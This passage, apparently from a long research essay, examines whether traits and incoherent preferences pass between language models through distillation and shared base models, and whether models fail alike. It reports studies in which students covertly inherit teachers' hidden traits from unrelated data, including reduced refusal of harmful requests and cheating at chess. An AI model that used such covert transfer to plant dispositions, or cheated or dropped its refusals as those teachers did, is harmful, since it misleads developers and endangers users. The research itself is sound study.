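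The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence, from small networks that recognize handwritten digits, that the overlap persists over many steps. Cloud and colleagues had trained a student network of this kind to recognize digits without showing it any, by having it match teacher outputs that did not stand for digits.

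The theorem also doesn't specify what a student language model picks up internally. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that it is mainly a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues found the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations under an instruction to love cats and under a neutral instruction.

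Removing this vector while the teacher wrote numbers left students with almost none of the preference. Adding it without the instruction gave students the preference. Fine-tuning had shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction, and reversing that shift removed more than half of the effect. The vector also helped predict which of 16 animal preferences would pass to students. Preferences for four animals that steering could not make the model favour did not pass at all. Different models arrange their activations differently, which would explain why a student with another base model fails to reconstruct the vector.

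This explanation is probably incomplete. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector if researchers applied one to the teacher, but not if they gave the teacher a written instruction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) compared steering with distillation on predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that the base model lacked entirely. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variance in those outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38%, and the best steering vector explained 39%. But on inputs between those used in training, the student explained 29% and the vector only 11%.

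### How robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. It appeared when they trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights, but not when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 13% with no system prompt.

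*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has since corrected part of this. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. Training all the weights also passed on the preference when there were far more lists, but more passes over the same lists did not have this effect. Commercial datasets are much larger than those in most of these experiments, so the failures on small datasets are not very reassuring.

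Researchers have also found that some preferences can pass between different base models, which revises the earlier finding that nothing does. Tang and colleagues trained many thousands of small student models on number lists. When the teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of students in one model family favoured the target animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points over their matched control. When the base models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, typically by less than one point over their matched control. Some preference even passed between models with different architectures.

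In on-policy distillation, however, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. Much of the effect came from the teacher's raised probability for words such as "bear", since removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced it. A rival that has only the teacher's text doesn't receive these probabilities for words the teacher never wrote.

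The number lists are therefore the closer comparison for distillation between competitors. They suggest that hidden preferences pass weakly from Claude to a Qwen model, for example, and much more strongly between two versions of the same model. *Beyond Owls* reports a similar failure to pass on a skill. Training on a Qwen teacher's unrelated answers made another Qwen model better at counting letters, but NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5% after such training, against 9.3% for its control.

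### How much of a trait passes

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured transfer as a proportion. They weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, by different amounts, and collected the teachers' answers to harmless questions. Students with the same base models trained on those answers, and the researchers tested everyone on 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio τ is the rise in the student's rate of harmful answers, compared with a control student, divided by the rise in the teacher's:

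τ = (student − control student) / (altered teacher − original teacher)

With the strongest alteration, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave harmful answers to 92% of the requests, up from 4%. Its student did so for 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so the student showed 61% of the teacher's increase (54 points out of 88). Less of the change transferred in Llama 2. A teacher that complied with 45% of the requests produced a student that complied with only 5%, and even the most altered teachers passed on only 25% to 32% of the change. The test was small, with only 100 requests. Answers to harmless questions may also have differed in visible ways, such as having fewer warnings, so some of the transfer may not have been hidden.

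A similar ratio can be worked out for the other experiments:

| Trait | What the student trained on | Baseline | Teacher | Student | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a list where ChatGPT does (Gudibande and colleagues) | ChatGPT conversations | 13% | 83% | 81% | 97% |
| Score on factual questions (Gudibande and colleagues) | ChatGPT conversations | 20 | 31 | 15 | −45% |
| Score on factual questions (Gudibande and colleagues) | ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 20 | 31 | 27 | 64% |
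| Counting letters (Dubiński and colleagues) | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27% | 95% | 60% | 48% |
| Replying in French if the prompt contains a woman's name (Dubiński and colleagues) | Number lists | 0% | 96% | 24% | 25% |
| Cheating at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | Number lists | 11% | about 100% | 58% | 53% |

The baseline figure is for the student's base model, except in the French experiment, where it is the rate for prompts with men's names. In the first row, the teacher's figure is how often a second ChatGPT answer also used a list. The last two rows, like the random-network experiment, come from students trained on the teacher's probabilities. When students were trained only on the teacher's text, the French rule transferred more weakly and required 50 times as much data, and the random-network skill did not transfer.

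In the four-developer market, closing a third of the gap to the leader was enough to cancel the effect of selection. Several of these ratios are higher than a third, but the highest ratios for hidden traits come from students that share their teacher's base model. Such traits should fade if each student becomes the next teacher. If each round passes on 0.61 of the change, 23% of the original change would be left after three rounds, and at 0.32 only 3% would be left. Llama 2's resistance to mild changes suggests an even faster decline. However, König and colleagues did not test repeated distillation, and they consider it possible that the effect builds up instead.

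Distillation passes on style very faithfully, and skills fairly faithfully if the teacher's text demonstrates them and the student's base model is good enough to use them. It is much less faithful for facts the student never learned and for dispositions that leave no visible sign in the text. Those dispositions hardly pass at all between rivals with different base models. Two competing models could therefore sound almost the same but differ considerably in how coherent their preferences are, which would give selection more variation to act on than their answers suggest.

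A filter that checks one answer at a time can miss inconsistencies between a teacher model's answers. The teacher might recommend caution when a question is worded one way and boldness when it is worded another, and each answer may be good by itself. The filter would then keep both, and the student would learn the contradiction as readily as anything else in the text.

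## Shared base models and the measurement of monoculture

Many AI products inherit their traits more directly than a distilled student does, because they start from another model's weights. A company selling a legal assistant and a company selling a maths tutor can both download the same Qwen model from Alibaba and train it further. Both products start with all of that model's inconsistencies and lose only those that further training happens to remove.

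Heavy reliance on the same models is called monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop variety, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the word for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends it to systems that share parts, such as training data or a base model. Other researchers apply it to models that different companies built separately but that give surprisingly similar answers.

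How much variation competition can select from depends on how the AI systems were built. If ten firms all run the same model, their systems can differ only in prompts, tools and other additions. If the firms each fine-tune the same base model, the models differ only as much as the fine-tuning changes them. If the firms built their models separately, the models may differ a great deal, and similar answers could come from copying, distillation, common training data or questions that have one right answer.

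Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), so a person who gets a wrong answer from one model has an 80% chance of getting a right answer from the other. Exactly one of the models is right on about 32 questions, which also gives customers something to choose between. Two copies of one model always give the same answers, so they are wrong on the same 20 questions and offer customers no choice.

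### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Firms can end up in a monoculture even when they know what works. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both, which is more accurate than the humans. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, their lists are identical, so the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice.

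In a simplified case of what can go wrong, one candidate is outstanding and the others are ordinary. Each human evaluator ranks her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, they rank her too low to be considered. The evaluators and the algorithm make their mistakes independently.

| Methods | Firm 1's chance of hiring her | Firm 2's chance | Chance that either does |
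|---|---|---|---|
| Both use human evaluators | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 a human | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

If both firms start with human evaluators, Firm 1 gains by switching to the algorithm. Firm 2 then gains by switching too, because 35% is better than 32.5%. Both firms are now worse off than at the start, and neither can do better by switching back on its own. The firms would find the outstanding candidate most often if one used the algorithm and the other a human evaluator, but that arrangement doesn't last.

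Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, given two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second does better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions, but others don't. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one.

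The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 when all use the algorithm and 0.552 when all use humans. In another example the loss is about 4%. Later work also suggests the harm is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a closely related model and describes the result as reassuring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm could average the judgements that firms would have made separately. In its simulations, this kind of shared average did best, separate judgements were a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

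The selection argument depends less on the size of the loss than on the process that produced it. Each firm adopted the algorithm because it gave that firm an advantage, and as a result the two firms no longer differed. Competition can therefore eliminate variation even when nobody follows a fashion or misjudges a rival's success.

### Shared parts and shared failures

Most firms don't run exactly the same system, so Bommasani and colleagues asked whether sharing some parts is enough to make systems fail together. They called the idea that it is the component-sharing hypothesis. To test it they needed a measure that doesn't just reflect how inaccurate the systems are, so they divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independent errors would produce:

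H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

H is 0.04/0.04 = 1 for the two independent models above and 0.20/0.04 = 5 for the two copies. The maximum H depends on accuracy, since two copies that are each wrong 2% of the time would have H = 50.

In one set of experiments, the researchers trained simple models on German credit records and American census data to predict things such as whether a person is employed or has health insurance. They trained the models for different tasks either on the same people's records or on separate samples of the same population. Sharing the records usually raised H but left the individual error rates almost unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

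Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues built models that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some from CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Contrary to the hypothesis, the models built from scratch failed together most. They suspect that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training prevented this in the models built from it.

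Among the models that did start from CLIP, those built by adding a simple classifier to its unchanged weights failed together more than those built by fine-tuning all the weights. The researchers found the same with models built from RoBERTa, a language model. But a method that kept 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged produced about as much joint failure as one that changed them all. The proportion of weights that two models share is therefore a poor predictor of how similarly they fail.

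Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why models trained on the same data might fail together. Sometimes a model gets a case wrong because of chance events during training, and another run on the same data may get it right. But if the data contain no examples of some rare group, every model trained on that data may reject a qualified member of the group, and repeating the training won't help. Contradictions in training data could work in either way. Two developers using the same data might resolve a contradiction differently by chance, or they might both reproduce it.

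### How many models descend from a few

Hugging Face is the main website for publishing open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers who publish a modified model there often record which model they started from, so researchers can reconstruct family trees. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, did this with data on 1.86 million models. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members in five generations. The original has 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed versions and 5 fine-tuned. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own.

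*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models and counts the new models that developers derive from them each month, excluding repackaged copies and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of these new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. At Qwen's February 2026 share, two new derivatives picked at random have a 48% chance of both coming from Qwen.

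Total counts of derivative models vary with the rules for counting. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026), which dates the Hugging Face report to 14 August.

These figures make the open models look more uniform than they are. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models of different sizes and generations, so two Qwen derivatives may have started from different weights. Fine-tuning is also only one way to use a model. Lambert and Brand report that on OpenRouter, a service through which customers pay to run models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model use in January 2026, at 31% and 27%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the use of open models became much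 less concentrated from early 2024, just as Qwen's share of derivatives was starting to rise.

The most popular base models also keep changing. Developers built mostly on Mistral's models at the start of 2024, then on Llama, and then on Qwen. Selection among base models is therefore fast, but there are few candidates. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that in 2025 fine-tuning became concentrated on the models of five organisations, even though many more were releasing models.

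### How far descendants drift

Laufer and colleagues compared related models by the descriptions that developers attach to them, such as licence, languages and task. Members of a family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If each child had changed at random, siblings should differ more from each other than from their parent, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Since the siblings were instead more alike, developers must be making the same kinds of change.

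Base models tend to support many languages, but their descendants tend to list only English. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 pairs, usually becoming more permissive, and the task differed in 23%. These changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

However, a developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, or change the weights thoroughly without updating the description, so neither is a reliable guide to behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) measures behaviour directly, by comparing how often models give each possible answer when limited to a single token. Of 163 models with known relatives, 59.5% gave answers most similar to those of a model in the same family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. Models clearly inherit some of their behaviour, but about two in five resembled a model from another family more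 than any relative.

### Wrong in the same way

Even models from different families often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions and asked how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
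|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after adjusting for developer and architecture. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect on agreement than the developer did.

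Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Manuscript scholars treat shared errors as evidence of a common source, and by that test the two models very probably share a source.

For the average pair, the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose one of the three wrong answers to each question accounts for three quarters of all mistakes and the other two account for an eighth each. Two independent models that are both wrong will then agree 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost exactly the HELM figure. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect and might partly explain why accurate models err alike, since every model that answers a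 miskeyed question correctly is marked as making the same error.

In the selection argument's terms, shared errors can weaken retention as well as variation, because developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A developer that uses such a judge to choose among candidate models won't remove the flaws that the candidates share with the judge.

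### Similar writing and similar forecasts

Questions without a right answer might show more clearly whether models are alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They used another model to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical.

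When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. In the study's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and most replied that time is a river.

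Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated requests, though they note in the current version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. Two responses to the same request are more similar than that because they share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8.

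Some of the original finding holds despite this criticism. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. In a new test of 15 models by Schaeffer and colleagues, 80.5% of responses about time mentioned a river, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Neither study asked people to write metaphors, so neither can show that models are more alike than people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does compare models with people. In it, 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice on coping with a loss. Then 21 models answered the same requests. Their English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and covered the preferences of only 41% of the people. This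 is good evidence that models' default answers have a narrow range, but not that the models can't answer differently, since a single model gave a much wider range when asked for four answers with diverse values.

Forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against what later happens. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three were effectively one forecaster with some noise.

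That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. If two people guess at random, independently of each other and of the facts, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. This is because both guesses are usually too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

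All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common flaw. Spiro also found that people's errors before ChatGPT's release had a similar pattern across topics, which would make sense if the models learned their biases from human writing. But this comparison covered only five topics.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers have faced the same problem with multiple-choice answers, metaphors and forecasts. They can't say that models agree too much without knowing how much the models would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no neutral baseline for this, and that any conclusion about monoculture depends on the baseline, models and questions the researcher chooses.

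A common baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so they would match on 68. If they are actually both right on 68 and both wrong on 8, they match on 76. They fail together twice as often as expected, and a researcher could report a monoculture.

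Now suppose that 50 of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model has a 60% chance on each of the other 50. Independent models would then both be right on all the easy questions and on 18 of the hard ones (0.6 × 0.6 × 50), and both wrong on 8 (0.4 × 0.4 × 50). This is what the researcher observed, so the result is no longer evidence of monoculture. If the models had both been wrong on only 6 questions, they would have agreed more often than the simple baseline predicts but less often than the new one does.

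Jo and colleagues applied this change to real data using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty d, and assumes that the chance of a correct response rises with aθ + d, where a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A higher d therefore means an easier item. They treated each answer option as an item, so the method can also account for tempting wrong answers. On the HELM data, most of the excess agreement vanished once they included difficulty, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

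This doesn't prove that the HELM models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If a study included only two models, and they were copies that both missed the same 20 of 100 questions, the method could treat those 20 as impossible and the other 80 as trivial. It would then find no unexplained agreement. If the researcher added eight unrelated models that mostly got the 20 questions right, the questions would no longer look hard, so difficulty would no longer explain why the copies failed them together.

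When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost independent. Their similarity emerged only as the researchers added other companies' models. The more complete a monoculture is, therefore, the harder it is to detect. Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline makes the models look independent, so a flexible enough baseline can hide monoculture entirely.

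Jo and colleagues leave open whether the models on HELM contain monoculture. The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are more varied, and some excess agreement remained among them after the researchers allowed for difficulty. Those models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than they matched any strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that this group contains some monoculture. They recommend that researchers decide in advance which causes of agreement to treat as normal, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

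### From shared errors to shared incoherence

The selection argument can avoid part of this dispute, because it requires systems to differ, not to be independent. If every model fails a question, customers can't use it to choose between models, whether the models failed because the question is hard or because they copied one another. In the example with 8 joint failures, there are 24 questions that exactly one model gets right, whichever baseline one prefers.

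But models can disagree about answers and still be equally coherent. Those two models differ on 24 questions but are equally accurate, since both score 80. Similarly, if one model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and another has all three preferences reversed, they disagree about every pair but are equally incoherent. A similarity measure would show maximum diversity, but selection for coherence could not favor either model.

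Models with highly correlated errors can still vary a lot in coherence. Two models could give identical answers to every question on HELM, including the same mistakes, yet one might change its answer 5% of the time when the questions are reworded and the other 30%. A test that uses only one wording of each question wouldn't detect this difference.

To measure that variation, a study would have to score each model's consistency, using reworded questions or sets of related choices, and then compare the scores to see how much they differ. Kim, Jiang, Spiro and their colleagues compared models with one another but did not score each model's consistency. The results of a study that did would still depend on which models it included. If it sampled mostly descendants of one Qwen model, it could find little variation only because it had left out the models that differ.

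A dominant family need not remove all the variation. Suppose that 69% of models come from one family and have an incoherence of 0.5, while half of the remaining models have an incoherence of 0.3 and half have 0.7. The variance is 0.0124, compared with 0.04 if the whole population were split equally between 0.3 and 0.7. The selection term is proportional to the variance, so selection for coherence would be 31% as strong as without the dominant family.

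## Whether incoherence is inherited, and whether it costs anything

Since early 2025, several research groups have scored how consistent individual models are. Their scores can be used to test the inheritance and advantage premises on coherence, rather than on accuracy or similarity. But the groups measured different kinds of consistency, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Measuring coherence in a model

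The most direct way to test for incoherence is to look for preference cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They then checked whether each model's choices among random sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, the pattern that a money pump exploits. Random choices would produce cycles in about a quarter of the sets, since two of the eight possible combinations of three choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

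A model shows a framing effect if its choice changes when only the description does. For example, it might favour a treatment with a 90% survival rate but reject the same treatment when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) score this and other cognitive biases by comparing a model's answers to two prompts. For anchoring, they ask the model how much to allocate for some purpose, once directly and once after asking whether the figure should be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

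A model can also contradict itself when it answers exactly the same question again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error is the squared bias plus the variance, and error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. If the right answer is 100, a model that answers 108 half the time and 112 the other half has a bias of 10 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/104, or about 4%. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its error-incoherence is 100%.

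### When the measures disagree

A model with the same circular preferences on every run is perfectly repeatable but still incoherent. The opposite combination is common too. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. These are some of their scores, where 1 is perfect:

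| Model | Avoids cycles | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores an irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet's choices had no cycles, but when the two portfolios were identical, it chose almost entirely by label. This did no harm, since either choice gave the same portfolio. Adding a third, plainly worse portfolio also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two. Llama's good scores may be partly due to insensitivity, since the same improvement in a portfolio moved Gemma 4's internal scores about 40 times as far as Llama's.

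Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used some of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the better version 99% of the time when it saw two versions side by side, but only 41.3% of its sequences met the standard.

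This test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at about one step in twelve. It is also lenient in one respect, because a model passes even if its choices don't respond to the improvements at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1% with reasoning, and its average curve was notably flat.

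Researchers also disagree about what counts as incoherence. Some models choose whichever option comes first when they have no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as expressing indifference, and average it out by presenting each pair in both orders. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count it as incoherence. They had 20 models choose between tasks that the models then had to start, and found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 when the tasks were answering questions. After they removed models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for answering questions, but only −0.25 for professional tasks, which chance could easily explain.

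Some cycles in a model's choices may come from mixing several coherent rankings, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, where majority preferences can form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. In dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*) found that random noise around a single ranking could not produce the cycles they saw in seven models, and that a mixture of consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

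### What a base model passes on

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether cognitive biases come from pretraining, from the instruction data used in fine-tuning, or from chance. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used with each. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores if biases come from the instruction data, while models with the same base should have similar scores if biases come from pretraining.

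The models grouped mainly by base model. When an algorithm sorted them into two groups without data on their origins, it separated OLMo from T5 with two exceptions. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

The effect is modest, though. With each model's 32 scores treated as coordinates, the average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases. Sharing a base brought models about 11% closer together, compared with about 4% for sharing instruction data. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so pretraining data may not explain the whole difference. And a model can show some of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping, without being inconsistent.

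Most of these biases reached full strength only with fine-tuning. One test measures whether a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgement of a valid argument. OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 with its original fine-tuning, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. After the datasets were swapped, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above it. Pretraining seems to have determined whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the score.

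Models that different companies fine-tune from the same base model should therefore inherit similar tendencies, but to different degrees. Some of these differences arise by chance, since bias scores varied between random seeds even when the model and data were the same. Selection can act on these chance differences too, because they are in the weights.

Deliberate training can change much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the target in each case. A base model's inconsistencies may survive ordinary fine-tuning mostly because nobody is trying to remove them.

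### What a teacher passes on

There is less evidence about distillation. It can remove random errors while passing on systematic ones, as *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) also notes, so framing effects and stable cycles should pass to students more reliably than random scatter does. A teacher that switches between several rankings is a harder case, because its answers would include examples of all of them, and a student that imitates those answers could learn the mixture.

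Several papers find that students inherit behaviour unevenly. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But in one test they leaked private information in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. These figures compare students with other models, not with their teachers, so the extra stereotyping could be a side effect of the training rather than inherited. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that students reproduced their teachers' long-winded reasoning without the policy behind it. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a student can perform well while its probabilities still differ substantially from its teacher's.

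Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might even make students more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini passed their test more often than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without it (54.1% against 41.3%). But they do not show that OpenAI distilled Mini from the larger model. The even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, which presumably had similar training, passed only 25.3% of the time without reasoning.

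A better test could adapt the design of *Imprinting* (2026), which studied attitudes to harm. *Imprinting* used one teacher that leaned towards accepting harmful requests and another that leaned against accepting them. It kept only science and mathematics questions that all the teachers had answered correctly, and trained a separate student on each teacher's answers. The new test could use teachers that differ in how often their preferences form cycles. Checking the students' preferences for cycles would show whether incoherence can pass from teacher to student through correct answers on unrelated subjects.

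### More coherent, more alike, or both

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer cycles and also ranked outcomes more similarly to one another. These are separate results, because equally coherent models can still rank outcomes differently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the similarity comes from overlapping pretraining data. Distillation and similar fine-tuning could also contribute.

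Greater coherence could still make models look more alike without changing their underlying rankings. Suppose two models have identical underlying rankings, but half the variance in each measured ranking is noise. The measured rankings will have a correlation of 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variance, the correlation rises to 0.9. Mazeika and colleagues fitted each ranking to many choices, which removes much of the noise, so a drop in noise probably explains only part of the convergence.

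Training equally large models on separate collections of text would help distinguish the explanations. If cycles became rarer with scale in every collection but rankings still differed between collections, scale would be producing the coherence and shared data the similarity. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the similarity depends on the task. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for categories of question but around 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors of professional work.

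Both trends could arise without market selection. Mazeika and colleagues' models include seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the differences between those sizes did not arise because customers rejected the less coherent ones. Larger models may learn more consistent rankings, which would count as transmission rather than selection in the Price equation.

If the best models all have almost no cycles, their cycle rates differ too little for selection to act on. But rates depend on the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that when models judged long answers to questions, cycle rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Rates in judging therefore vary considerably, at least among these models.

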